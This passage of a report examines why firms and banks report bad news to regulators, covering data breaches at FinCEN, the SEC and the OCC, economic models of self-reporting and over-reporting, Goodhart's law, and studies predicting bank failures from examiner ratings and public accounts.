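The known breaches can't be used to estimate how often secrecy fails, because a breach becomes public only when someone detects it or the person responsible wants publicity. A foreign intelligence service that copied bank filings undetected would not be counted. The known cases do show that breaches happen at well-resourced agencies, and they provide some evidence of how filers react.

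In 2016 hackers broke into the part of EDGAR, the SEC's electronic filing system, where companies tested their submissions. Some companies had run tests with real, unpublished earnings announcements. The SEC alleged in a January 2019 complaint that traders used the stolen documents ahead of at least 157 announcements and made at least $4.1 million. The SEC had detected the intrusion in 2016, but learned only in August 2017 that someone might have traded on the stolen information.

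The stolen documents were not early-warning reports, and most would have become public within hours or days. But the thieves profited because they read them first, and a notice that a large fund had lost a fifth of its value would be worth money for the same reason. Companies had to keep filing through EDGAR, although they could stop putting real figures in test submissions. The clearest change came from the SEC, which in December 2017 gave large fund groups nine more months before they had to file new portfolio reports through EDGAR, while it reviewed the system's security. The delay left the SEC with less data during those months than it had planned to collect.

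The FinCEN Files came from an insider, Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards, a senior adviser at FinCEN who passed suspicious activity reports to a journalist at BuzzFeed News. BuzzFeed shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, and in September 2020 news organisations around the world published stories based on more than 2,100 reports, which described over $2 trillion in transactions between 1999 and 2017. A court sentenced Edwards to six months in prison.

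The leak exposed customers who had not been charged with a crime, since a report records only a suspicion. It also showed that several large banks kept moving money for customers they had reported. The public could not have learned this from the banks or from FinCEN, because the rule that keeps a suspect from learning about a report also hides what happened after the bank filed it.

There is no sign that banks filed fewer reports afterwards. The Consortium counted more than 12 million from 2011 to 2017, or about 1.7 million a year, compared with 4.6 million in fiscal year 2023. But these counts are weak evidence that banks still trusted FinCEN, because banks face penalties for not filing. A bank that had lost trust would probably keep filing but write blander narratives, which a count would not show.

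### Two cases from 2026

In late January 2026 an intruder used a French civil servant's stolen login details to search FICOBA, the national register of bank accounts. Help Net Security's *Data on 1.2 million French bank accounts accessed in registry breach* (2026) reports that the intruder could view account numbers, names, addresses and, in some cases, tax numbers. The register does not record balances, and the French banking federation said the information was not enough to make a transfer. It could still help a fraudster set up false direct debits.

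FICOBA is a register rather than an early-warning scheme, but early-warning filings could be breached the same way. The intruder used the account of a civil servant who had access as part of an exchange of information between ministries, according to the official statement quoted in ITPro's *A single compromised account gave hackers access*. Each agency with lawful access to a filing adds people whose passwords someone could steal. This is a drawback of the sharing that makes Form PF useful to the Oversight Council.

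In the second case, also at FinCEN, the agency disclosed on 24 November 2026 unauthorised access to what it called "a limited subset of its systems", as ABC News' *Treasury's FinCEN says 'cybersecurity incident' includes 'unauthorized access' of some systems* (2026) reported. FinCEN took some systems offline but did not say which systems the intruder had reached or whether the intruder had taken any data, so the number of exposed records is unknown and may be zero. Eurasia Review's *Money Moves Faster Than The Warning* cites a Reuters report in which a person familiar with the investigation said there was no evidence of a breach of the main database of bank reports.

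Even if nothing leaked, FinCEN may have received many warnings late. Hummingbird, a company that files suspicious activity reports for financial institutions, found on 18 November that it could no longer deliver them in batches, so it queued them. Nobody has publicly established that the intrusion caused this. According to IBTimes UK's *US Treasury's FinCEN Investigates Unauthorised Access to Some Systems*, FinCEN gave institutions that used the automated channel until 30 December to file reports due from 18 November onwards. A report due on 18 November could arrive six weeks late, on top of the 30 days the bank already had. The ordinary filing website and a telephone line for urgent cases stayed open, so a bank could still submit an alarming report.

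The secrecy rules may also make it harder to help anyone whose data the intruder did obtain. French officials could write to the people in FICOBA, because everyone knows that the register exists and that it lists their accounts. *FinCEN's Holiday Hack*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that FinCEN cannot easily do the same for someone named in a suspicious activity report, since that person is not allowed to know about it. A vaguely worded letter might avoid revealing the report, because FinCEN also receives routine reports of large cash transactions, which are not secret from the customer. But the recipient would then have little idea what had been in the stolen file. The institute concludes that the government should collect much less financial information, but the difficulty exists whether or not one accepts that conclusion.

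### The breach at the Comptroller's office

The best evidence that filers react to a breach comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises more than 1,000 US banks. Major banks reduced the information they shared with the OCC after intruders read its staff's email for well over a year. Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* reports that the breach involved more than 100 accounts and 150,000 emails and began in June 2023, though S&P Global reports that it began in May.

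According to a letter that the OCC (2025) sent to bank chief executives on 14 April, Microsoft alerted the agency to unusual activity on 11 February 2025, and the OCC confirmed the next day that it was unauthorised. The agency classified the breach as a major incident on 7 April and notified Congress a day later. In the letter, the OCC confirmed that the intruder had accessed information that banks had provided for supervision, and promised to tell each bank whose information was involved.

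The next day, Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025) reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon had stopped sending the OCC information electronically. S&P Global also named Bank of America among the banks that had paused some sharing. The banks feared for the security of their own networks, and Finextra mentioned concern that criminals could use the stolen material to plan attacks or extort money. Banks are not supposed to choose how much their examiners see. In GRC Report's *OCC Email Breach Prompts JPMorgan & BNY Mellon to Curb Data Sharing*, a former OCC enforcement official called the response a fundamental challenge to the agency's authority to examine banks.

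Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and the reports concern the electronic channel, so the banks may have supplied the same information in other ways. The reports also concern material for examinations, and none describes a bank failing to send a notice that a specific trigger required. Still, the episode suggests that a compulsory scheme depends on some cooperation, at least from firms large enough to resist.

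### Leaving the data with the firm

In July 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) changed how examiners handle the most sensitive material. Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling Of Highly Sensitive Examination Information* lists examples such as diagrams of a bank's computer network and descriptions of its security weaknesses. The bank flags such material when an examiner asks for it. The examiner may then read it at the bank or through the bank's systems, or accept a redacted version, instead of taking a copy. The bank cannot refuse to show it, and examiners can still decide, with a supervisor's approval, that the agency needs to keep it.

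According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the agencies also promised to tell affected banks about a potential or confirmed material breach of supervisory information within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevents this. Under that promise, the OCC's confirmation on 12 February 2025 might have led to a warning by 15 February instead of a letter in mid-April. Including potential breaches matters because the OCC learned only during its later review that the emails contained sensitive information. But the promise has no legal force. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) contrasts it with the rule that makes banks report their own serious breaches within 36 hours.

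The financial industry wants stronger protections. SIFMA, a trade group for securities firms and banks, complains in its guide *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) that a firm can see little of what happens to its data once they leave its systems. It recommends screen-sharing, on-site review and applications that the firm hosts.

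Letting the bank keep the documents works well for a network diagram, which an examiner may need to study only once. It would work badly for the daily cash-flow reports that the Fed collects, because their value comes from comparing many banks over a long period, and the Fed cannot do that if each bank keeps its own figures. A bank that hosts the documents may also be able to see which ones the examiner opened, and so work out what the examiner suspects.

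## What economic theory says about when firms report truthfully

After the OCC breach, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon reportedly stopped sending the agency information electronically. An economist would say that they had compared the consequences of continuing and stopping. In most economic models, a firm with bad news reports it only if it expects reporting to hurt it less than keeping quiet. These models leave out honesty and habit, which also make people report things that hurt them, but they still help show which changes in the law should make a firm more willing to report.

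### Reporting compared with silence

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) sets out the standard model. People choose whether to do something harmful. An authority examines a fraction *p* of them and fines anyone it finds guilty an amount *s*. Anyone who confesses pays a smaller sum *r* and avoids the examination. A guilty person therefore confesses if *r* is no more than *ps*, the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the fine is $1 million and the authority examines one person in ten, a guilty person will pay up to $100,000 to confess.

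Kaplow and Shavell's main result is that confessions save the authority money without weakening deterrence. Suppose 200 of 1,000 factories break a rule, and each examination costs $50,000. Without confessions, the authority examines 100 factories for $5 million. If it charges $100,000 for a confession, all 200 guilty factories come forward, and it has to examine only 80 of the other 800, for $4 million. Breaking the rule still costs a factory $100,000 on average, so no more factories break it than before. (The authority also has to process 200 confessions, and Kaplow and Shavell accept that this could use up the saving.)

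They also conclude that the authority should examine firms most often when they report nothing, and should set the penalty for concealment as high as it can. A higher penalty produces the same confessions with fewer examinations.

Kaplow and Shavell's model is about harm that people have already caused, whereas a broker that is short of capital may not have harmed anyone. The main purpose of an early-warning report is to help limit damage, and they mention this benefit only in a footnote, which says that early news of a toxic spill can help to contain the harm. But the broker still has to compare what it would lose by reporting with what it would lose by staying silent, so the model's basic condition still applies.

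The original model also has no leaks. The extension that follows adds them and is not part of Kaplow and Shavell's paper. Let *S* be what the firm pays after reporting, including the cost of any investigation that the report prompts. Let *q* be the chance that the report leaks, and *L* the cost of a leak to the firm. Let *p* be the chance that the agency discovers a concealed problem, and *F* the penalty for concealment. The firm reports when

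*S* + *qL* ≤ *pF*

Suppose the penalty for concealing a problem is $100 million and the agency discovers one concealed problem in ten. Staying silent then costs the firm $10 million on average. Reporting costs $2 million, plus another $200 million in lost customers and withdrawn loans if the report leaks. If the chance of a leak is 5 percent, reporting costs an average of $12 million ($2 million plus 5 percent of $200 million), so the firm stays silent. If the chance is 1 percent, reporting costs an average of $4 million, so the firm reports. Reporting costs less than silence whenever the chance of a leak is below 4 percent.

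Confidentiality protections reduce *q*, while use limits and safe harbours reduce *S*. A 2026 proposal to limit AI developers' liability would also reduce *S* for the claims it covered. In this example, the risk of a leak matters much more than *S*. With a 5 percent chance of a leak, a complete safe harbour would reduce the cost of reporting to $10 million, just low enough for the firm to report truthfully. The agency could instead raise the penalty for concealment to $120 million or its detection rate to 12 percent.

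The formula probably exaggerates how much leaks deter reporting, because it assumes that a silent firm's problem never becomes public. An agency that catches a firm hiding something will often bring a public case, and the firm then pays the penalty and loses its customers too. If discovery always leads to publicity, silence costs 10 percent of $300 million, or $30 million, and the firm will accept a leak risk of up to 14 percent. Secrecy therefore matters most for problems that might otherwise go unnoticed, such as a heavy loss that a fund makes up the following month.

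Both versions assume that the firm knows the odds and cares only about average costs. Kaplow and Shavell show that confession is more attractive to people who dislike risk, because it replaces a gamble with a fixed payment. That advantage shrinks if reports can leak, because reporting is then also a gamble. If a leak would bankrupt a firm, the firm might stay silent even when the chance of a leak is only 1 percent.

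Kaplow and Shavell offer three explanations for why some people do not confess in practice. The reduction in penalty for confessing may be too small, and they think it often is. People may also underestimate the penalty or not realise what they have done. Others know from their own circumstances that the authority is unlikely to catch them. Statistical studies do find under-reporting, but the remedy depends on the explanation, because a larger reduction won't lead a firm to report a problem it doesn't know it has.

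### When penalties produce too many reports

Kaplow and Shavell's advice to set the highest possible penalty for concealment can backfire when filers are unsure whether they have anything to report. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2006; final version 2011) shows this for banks' reports of suspicious transactions. In the model, the bank is an honest informant rather than a criminal. It can spend money investigating a transaction, which yields informative but not conclusive evidence, before deciding whether to report it. The government fines the bank only for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, so the bank faces no fine for reporting an innocent customer.

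The following figures are invented, but the calculation is from Takáts's model. One transaction in ten is laundering, and the bank's assessment is right 90 percent of the time. Looking into a transaction costs $500, and filing a report another $100. The "expected penalty" is the fine for an unreported case of laundering multiplied by the chance that the government discovers it. The table shows the bank's average cost per transaction.

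| Expected penalty | Doesn't look | Looks, reports only what seems suspicious | Looks, reports everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | **$500** | $568 | $600 |
| $7,000 | $700 | **$588** | $600 |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | $618 | **$600** |

If the fine is $5,000, the bank's cheapest choice is to ignore the problem and pay the occasional fine. At $7,000, it examines transactions and reports only the suspicious ones, which is what the government wants. At $10,000, it reports everything, because even a transaction that seems innocent has about a 1.2 percent chance of being laundering. Leaving it out therefore costs $122 on average, while reporting it costs $100.

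Selective reports are valuable because they help the government choose which transactions to investigate. A transaction that the bank reports selectively has a 50 percent chance of being laundering, compared with 10 percent for transactions in general. If the bank reports every transaction, the chance that a reported one is laundering falls to 10 percent, so the reports provide no useful information. The government then catches no more launderers than it would without reports, but the bank has still paid to monitor transactions and file the reports. In Takáts's model, society would be better off with no fines than with fines this high.

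The volume of reports is also a problem, because agencies have limited staff. Suppose a moderate penalty produces 300 reports, 60 of them about real crimes, and a severe one produces 3,000 reports, 90 of them about real crimes. An agency that can check only 150 reports, chosen at random, would find about 30 crimes under the moderate penalty and four or five under the severe one, even though the severe penalty brings in more reports of real crimes.

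Agencies can choose reports by searching for names they already know and using software to rank the rest. But 30 crimes in the larger pile is nearly seven times as many as the agency would find by choosing at random. Finding that many may be possible if the reports contain enough detail, but it is much less likely if banks fill them with standard phrases to save time.

Takáts proposes lower fines, and a safe harbour under which a bank with a good reporting record would face no fines for a period. He also suggests charging banks a fee for each report, which follows from the model. Suppose investigating a transaction costs $1,000 instead of $500. Any penalty large enough to make the bank investigate is now also large enough to make it report everything. A fee of $50 per report solves this, because it makes pointless reports more expensive. The government could return the money to the industry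 as a whole, so that the fee would still discourage pointless reports without costing the industry money.

Another surprising result is that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government will investigate a more serious crime more thoroughly and so discover more unreported cases. If investigators become 50% more likely to find unreported laundering and the fine stays the same, the expected penalty rises from $7,000 to $10,500, and the bank starts to report everything.

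American figures from the period fit the model. Deposit-taking banks filed about 20,000 more reports each year between 1997 and 2000, and about 45,000 more each year between 2001 and 2004. Fines rose steeply, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks were filing reports regardless of how suspicious a transaction was. This evidence is suggestive, but prosecutions can fall for many reasons, and Takáts has to assume that the amount of laundering stayed roughly constant.

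Evidence from Italy is more encouraging about pressure on banks. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found that banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which pressure helps until it becomes excessive. But a rise in reports alone does not show that banks are reporting too much.

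The model rests on five assumptions: a short report cannot convey everything the bank knows; the bank is penalised only for what it misses; it can never be certain about a transaction; it must examine a transaction before it can report it; and nobody can later reconstruct what it saw. The narrative in a suspicious activity report is an attempt to address the first limitation, since a bank can write that it has only a slight suspicion.

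The last assumption does not hold for a broker's capital notice. An examiner can recalculate the broker's capital from its books, so the SEC can punish a missing notice severely without prompting healthy brokers to file needlessly. Heavy penalties are therefore much less likely to produce needless reports when the trigger is a number than when it depends on judgement, such as "suspicious" or "serious".

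### When the agency should publish what it knows

An agency that has received truthful reports can help investors and customers protect themselves by publishing them, but publication can also do harm. *Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) studies a regulator that has learned which banks are weak. Publishing this information can prevent banks from sharing risks with each other, just as people can't insure one another against an illness once everyone knows who has it. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. In some cases, however, banks can share risks only if the regulator publishes something.

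An example with invented figures shows how both can be true. Ten banks must each raise $100 million by selling assets, or they will fail. Five have assets worth $140 million each, and the other five have assets worth $80 million each. Buyers can't tell the banks apart, so they pay the average, $110 million, and all ten banks survive. If the regulator names the weak banks, those banks can raise only $80 million each, and all five fail.

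Now suppose a crisis reduces the values to $110 million and $60 million. The average is $85 million, so all ten banks fail if the regulator publishes nothing. If it publishes everything, only the five strong banks survive. But it can do better by naming only four of the weak banks. The other six have assets worth almost $102 million on average, so all six survive, including one weak bank. In a 2015 version of their paper, Goldstein and Leitner conclude that a regulator should publish nothing in normal times and part of what it knows in bad times.

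Goldstein and Leitner assume the regulator already has the information. Prescott (2008), in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?*, asks how the regulator gets it, and argues that publication makes information harder for supervisors to collect. In the earlier formula, if the regulator publishes every report, the chance of a "leak" is 100 percent and reporting costs the firm $202 million instead of $4 million. Prescott also argues that letting banks release their own examination results would have the same effect as making supervisors publish them, which supports the ban on banks advertising their ratings.

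Publication can be easier to defend during a crisis. In 2009 the Federal Reserve published the results of its stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe downturn. The results included projected losses for individual banks, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Should Regulators Reveal Information About Banks* (2014). The Richmond Fed argued that publishing the results made sense because the purpose was to reassure investors, and only credible disclosure could do that. It did not think the same reasoning necessarily applied to routine examinations.

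Early-warning reports are closer to routine examinations, because the agency depends on what firms tell it. Publishing only in bad times does not fully solve the problem either. If firms expect the agency to publish during a crisis, they have most reason to stay silent just as a crisis begins, when their reports would be most useful. An agency that wants to be able to publish might therefore do better to publish totals, such as the number of funds that reported large losses, without naming the funds.

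### Goodhart's law

Firms can also avoid having to report by changing the number that triggers a report. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as worded in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The blog post *goodhart as epistemologist* points out that Goodhart was not objecting to targets in general and did not say the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

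Suppose that, before any reporting rule exists, 100 of 1,000 brokers have capital below a certain level. Twenty of them fail within a year, compared with nine of the 900 above the level. Brokers with low capital are 20 times as likely to fail, so a regulator requires brokers to report when their capital falls below that level. Once the rule applies, 15 of the 20 brokers heading for failure take out short-term loans that count as capital, which keeps them just above the level. Five of the 85 brokers that report then fail (about 6 percent), compared with 24 of the 915 that don't (almost 3 percent). A broker that reports is now only about twice as likely to fail as one that doesn't, rather than 20 times as likely.

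The collapse is this bad because the weakest brokers are the ones that adjust their figures. If they had raised lasting capital from their owners instead, some of them would have survived, and the rule would have worked. For any risk indicator, it therefore matters whether a firm can improve the number more cheaply than it can reduce the risk.

One defence against gaming is to keep the details of the test secret. Leitner and Williams, in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, ask whether regulators should reveal the models they use in stress tests. Banks game the test if they know the model, but secrecy may lead them to avoid investments that would benefit society, for fear of failing. The regulator can reduce that fear by making the test easier, although some disclosure may still be best.

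Hiding the test can work for the daily cash-flow data that large banks send the Federal Reserve, but not for an event notice, because a firm has to know the trigger to report reaching it. The law can make the trigger vague, as it does with "suspicious" transactions, but firms may then again report so much that real warnings are hard to pick out. A precise trigger is easier to enforce, but firms can also game it more easily.

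### When the firm does not know its own risk

Kaplow and Shavell's model depends on people knowing what they have done. They give the counterexample of a firm that doesn't know that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. A discount for confessing won't make that firm report itself, and a penalty will do so only if it gives the firm a reason to find out.

Whether the firm has that reason depends on what the law punishes. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 20 percent chance of finding a reportable problem. As before, reporting costs $4 million when the leak risk is 1 percent, and concealment costs $10 million on average. If the law punishes only firms that knew about a problem and hid it, testing costs the firm $1.8 million on average and not testing costs nothing, so the firm is better off not testing. If the law punishes any failure to report, whether or not the firm knew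 about the problem, not testing costs $2 million on average, so the firm runs the test.

This result no longer holds if the leak risk rises to 5 percent. The firm would then hide any problem it found, so testing would cost it $3 million on average and it would again choose not to test. Poor secrecy can therefore stop a firm from looking for problems as well as from reporting them. The example ignores the firm's own interest in finding a problem early enough to fix it, which may be the main reason firms test at all. A legal duty to test and record the results is a more direct solution, since an agency can check whether a firm ran the test even when nobody knows what the test would have found.

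The bank in Takáts's model can't be sure which transactions are laundering, but it at least knows how reliable its judgement is. If the bank in the table were right only 60 percent of the time, its suspicion would raise the chance of laundering from 10 percent to 14 percent. No fine could then make it check transactions and report only the suspicious ones, unless checking cost less than half as much as filing a report. At 50 percent accuracy the bank would be guessing, and no fine would work however little checking cost.

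In Goldstein and Leitner's setting, it can help if banks don't know what their own assets are worth. Weak banks survive because strong banks sell at the average price. A bank that knew its assets were worth $140 million might refuse to sell them for $110 million if it had another way to raise cash, and the average price would then fall. But the regulator has to know which banks are weak. If it relies only on the banks' reports, and the banks don't know, it has nothing to publish or keep secret.

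Anthropic can measure the share of its research that AI systems do with only high-level supervision, but it can't say with confidence how dangerous that share is. Making developers report "serious risk" requires a judgement they may be unable to make, and heavy penalties would push them to report everything. If the law requires them to report the share instead, they can comply without understanding the risk. But a developer can also lower the reported share by redefining "high-level supervision", and if its managers rely on the same figure, they may mislead themselves as well as the agency.

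## What statistical studies show about prediction and honesty

Theory can show what would make a firm report truthfully, but only data can show how often firms do and whether the figures they report predict trouble at all. Researchers have studied both questions mostly in American banks, because thousands of banks fill in the same form every quarter, examiners visit and grade them, and hundreds have failed since the 1980s.

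Much of the information in these studies is public. The quarterly form, known as the call report, sets out a bank's balance sheet and income, and anyone can read it. The grade that examiners give the bank is secret. It runs from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one that examiners think very likely to fail soon. Supervisors call it the CAMEL rating, after capital, assets, management, earnings and liquidity. (It became CAMELS in 1997, when they added sensitivity to market risk.)

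These studies give indirect evidence on early-warning reports. A rating is an examiner's judgement, which the bank does not file, and none of the studies tests an event notice like the broker's capital warning. The studies show whether an agency with private access learns anything that a careful reader of the public accounts would miss, and how much banks' accounts change when someone checks them.

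### From a quarterly form to a probability

The Federal Reserve used to run two statistical models under the name SEER, the System for Estimating Examination Ratings. *Could a CAMELS downgrade model improve off-site surveillance?* explains that one model estimated each bank's chance of failing within two years, and the other produced a "shadow" rating from the bank's latest accounts. If either model marked a bank as risky, supervisors looked at that bank more closely.

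Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, built a failure model much like one the Fed was using at the time. They used banks' accounts from the end of 1985 to measure seven items as a share of each bank's assets: equity, loans at least 90 days overdue, loans no longer accruing interest, foreclosed property, net income, investment securities and large certificates of deposit. They then used probit, a standard statistical method, to find the weights on these items that best fitted the record of which banks failed in the two years from April 1986. Anyone can apply those weights to newer accounts to get each bank's probability of failure.

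A version with three items and invented weights shows the arithmetic. Each item is a percentage of assets:

score = −1.5 − 0.2 × equity + 0.15 × bad loans − 0.3 × net income

Probit turns the score into a probability by taking the area under a standard bell curve to the left of the score. A healthy bank with 9 percent equity, 1 percent bad loans and 1 percent income scores −3.45, which gives a 0.03 percent chance of failure. A bank with 4 percent equity and 8 percent bad loans that is losing 1 percent of its assets scores −0.8, which gives a 21 percent chance.

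The FDIC's SCOR model also uses call reports, but it predicts examiners' ratings rather than failure. According to *Early warning models for bank supervision*, it estimates the probability that a bank will receive each of the five ratings at its next examination. For a bank now rated 2, the model might give a 5 percent chance of a 1, 60 percent of another 2, 25 percent of a 3, 8 percent of a 4 and 2 percent of a 5. The chance of a downgrade would be 35 percent. The FDIC can send its examiners to the banks where that chance is highest. Downgrades are much more common than failures, so there are more cases for fitting this kind of model.

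The Federal Reserve replaced SEER with a new model, SR-SABR, starting with the accounts for December 2005, but the method is still used elsewhere. A federal rule on deposit insurance, in a copy that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026, contains an FDIC model of the chance that a bank will fail within three years. The model uses call reports going back to 1985 and averages the weights from three separate estimates.

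### How long an examiner's grade lasts

Cole and Gunther wanted to know how quickly a bank's rating becomes outdated. They had ratings for 9,880 banks at the end of 1987, some based on accounts from the previous few weeks and others on accounts more than a year old. Of these banks, 244 failed between April 1988 and March 1990. Cole and Gunther ranked the banks from worst to best by rating, ranked them again by their model's probability of failure, and counted how many of the failed banks were in the worst tenth of each list.

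| Date of the accounts behind the rating | Banks | Failures caught by ratings | Failures caught by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Third quarter of 1987 or later | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Second quarter of 1987 or later | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| First quarter of 1987 or later | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| Any date | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| 1986 or earlier only | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

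A fresh rating predicts slightly better than the model. Once the sample includes ratings three quarters old, the model predicts better, and it does far better among banks whose ratings date from 1986 or before. So after about six months, seven public numbers predict better than a confidential judgement by trained people who have been inside the bank, because the numbers are updated every quarter.

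The comparison is a little unfair to examiners, who never meant the rating to forecast failure. The rating also has only five grades, so Cole and Gunther had to break ties by averaging the component scores. However, they got similar results for other two-year periods between 1988 and 1992. A journal version, *Predicting Bank Failures*, was published in 1998.

The ratings perform better in more recent data. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations of around 10,000 banks between 2000 and 2023. Around 550 of those banks failed. If you randomly pick one bank that will fail within a year and one that won't, the failing bank has the worse rating about 96 percent of the time (counting ties as half). The ratings tend to predict failure within a year better than measures from the public accounts do, but simple public measures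 do better over longer periods.

In the last year before a bank's failure, 70 percent of ratings were a 5 and only 7 percent were a 1 or 2. But over the last five years before failure, 52 percent were a 1 or 2. A supervisor who relied on the rating alone would often have had no warning three or four years ahead, when a bank still has time to raise capital or stop making bad loans.

The one-year result is also partly circular. American banks now usually fail because supervisors close them, and rarely because depositors run. The officials who decide on a closure know the bank's rating. If a bank is rated 5 in March and closed in September, the rating was partly a forecast and partly a sign of what supervisors already planned to do. Correia and colleagues make this point too, and it is a good reason not to take the 96 percent as a measure of foresight.

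### Missed failures and false alarms

A model can flag most of the banks that will fail and still be wrong about most of the banks it flags. Suppose 50 of 5,000 banks will fail, and the model flags 80 percent of those 50 and 5 percent of the other 4,950. It then flags 40 banks that will fail and about 248 that won't, so it is right about only about one in seven of the banks it flags.

Cole and Gunther's figures show that the example is realistic. A tenth of 9,880 banks is 988, and the 988 banks that the model rated worst included 88 percent of the 244 failures, or about 215. The other 773 or so survived the two years. Only about one in five of the flagged banks failed, even though this was one of the worst periods for American banks since the Depression.

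In a calm year, a larger share of the same model's alarms are false, because fewer banks fail. If only 10 of the 5,000 banks are going to fail, it catches 8 and still flags about 250 healthy ones, so only about one alarm in 32 is correct. Early-warning reports in general have this problem, because the harms they concern are usually rare.

A supervisor can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but will then miss more failures. Correia and colleagues report two points on this trade-off for the confidential ratings. One threshold catches around 75 percent of failures and flags less than 1 percent of healthy banks, while a looser one catches close to 90 percent and flags around 5 percent. If 50 of 5,000 banks fail, the looser threshold catches about seven more failures and flags roughly 200 more healthy banks.

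Whether one true alarm in seven is good enough depends on what an alarm leads to. If it leads to an extra examination, 248 false alarms would take about 7,700 days of examining, at the average length of 31 days. When a bank fails, the FDIC loses an average of 23 cents for each dollar of the bank's assets. If the 40 banks with true alarms had $300 million of assets each, their failures would cost the FDIC about $2.8 billion. If early examinations saved a fiftieth of that, the savings would pay for the examinations prompted by false alarms at about $7,000 a day. But if the law required supervisors to seize every flagged bank, a rate of one in seven would be unacceptable.

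By law, an insurer's risk-based capital ratio sets the state commissioner's minimum response. Grace, Harrington and Klein (1998), in *Risk-Based Capital and Solvency Screening in Property-Liability Insurance*, found that the ratio by itself has relatively low power to identify weak insurers. They compared it with FAST, a system of financial ratios that regulators introduced in 1993 to screen insurers for closer attention. Adding the capital ratio to FAST scores improved the results somewhat, though Grace and colleagues call that evidence limited.

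The ratio with legal force was therefore a weak predictor on its own. That may be acceptable, because a legal trigger has to be something that an insurer can calculate and a court can check, and it has to justify taking over a company, whereas a screening score only has to help an analyst decide which file to open next. Still, the finding suggests that a commissioner should not treat a ratio of 320 percent as proof that an insurer is sound.

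False alarms are harder to count than the examples imply, because a warning can prompt action that prevents the failure. About 30 percent of banks rated 5, the worst rating, fail within three years, compared with 6 percent of those rated 4 and almost none of those rated 1 or 2. The statistics count the other 70 percent of banks rated 5 as false alarms. Some of them were probably never in much danger, but others were correctly flagged and survived because supervisors made them raise capital or cut their dividends.

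A correct warning can also be useless if the agency already knows the firm is in trouble. Many of the banks that the SEER models flagged were already in poor condition, according to *Could a CAMELS downgrade model improve off-site surveillance?*, so supervisors would have been watching them anyway. A fair test of a new report would count only the troubled firms that the agency did not already know about. Most of the success rates above are too high by that standard.

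### What the secret information adds

*Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) examines the accounts of most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024 and finds that failures are highly predictable from simple public measures. Failing banks show rising losses on their assets, shrinking capital and growing dependence on expensive funding. On this evidence, someone could argue that an agency does not need confidential reports, and that the government should instead make banks publish good accounts so that anyone can predict failures from them.

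Research on large banks partly supports this argument. *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* (Berger, Davies and Flannery, 2000) examined large bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks, from 1989 to 1992. It found that share and bond prices generally predicted changes in a company's performance better than supervisors' assessments did, except when supervisors had recently inspected the company. Lopez, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, found in a separate study that securities prices signalled changes in supervisors' ratings up to a year before supervisors made them.

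Berger and colleagues found that supervisors and bond rating agencies each had information that would have improved the other's forecasts. Supervisors' assessments had little relation to share prices, perhaps because shareholders can gain a great deal if a risky bank does well, whereas supervisors mostly worry about it doing badly.

Most banks have no traded shares or bonds, so private information should matter more for them. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, tested this with 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. They predicted each rating from the company's previous rating, its accounts and market data, which together explained 70 to 80 percent of the variation. The rest could reflect private information or the examiner's mood.

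To tell these apart, Beyhaghi and colleagues looked at when examiners departed from the prediction. If the departures reflect private information, they should be larger when the examiner has seen more, and they were. Examiners who visited in person departed from the prediction by 0.027 of a grade more than those who worked remotely, and this difference came mainly from companies without traded shares. Examiners based more than 50 miles away stayed 0.033 of a grade closer to the prediction than those nearby.

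These are small numbers on a five-grade scale, and even the average departure is only about 0.22 of a grade. But when a rating was one grade tougher than predicted, the company's assets fell by 5.9 percent and its capital ratio rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Beyhaghi and colleagues take this as a sign that the ratings carry information. But a bad rating can bring restrictions on dividends and mergers, so a company has to react even if the examiner was wrong. Better evidence is that unexpectedly lenient ratings preceded a rise in bad loans of 0.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.3 percent. Even then, the leniency might have encouraged the risk-taking.

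Peek, Rosengren and Tootell (1999) ran the most direct test of secret information in *Is Bank Supervision Central to Central Banking?*, which examined whether confidential bank ratings could improve forecasts of the whole economy. They calculated the share of all bank assets held by banks with a rating of 5, then compared it with the errors in unemployment and inflation forecasts made by three commercial or academic forecasters and by the Fed's own staff.

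When the share rose by one percentage point, unemployment a year later was more than a quarter of a point higher than the forecasts, and inflation was 1.33 points lower. To see whether public information could explain this, Peek and colleagues added five public measures of banks' health. Only one of the 40 estimates for these measures was statistically significant. The secret ratings remained significant for unemployment at all forecast horizons from one to four quarters, but for inflation only at four quarters.

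The Fed's staff made the same errors as the outsiders, even though the Fed held ratings that would have improved its forecasts. Most of the staff who prepared the forecasts were not allowed to see the ratings, because circulating them widely would have risked a leak.

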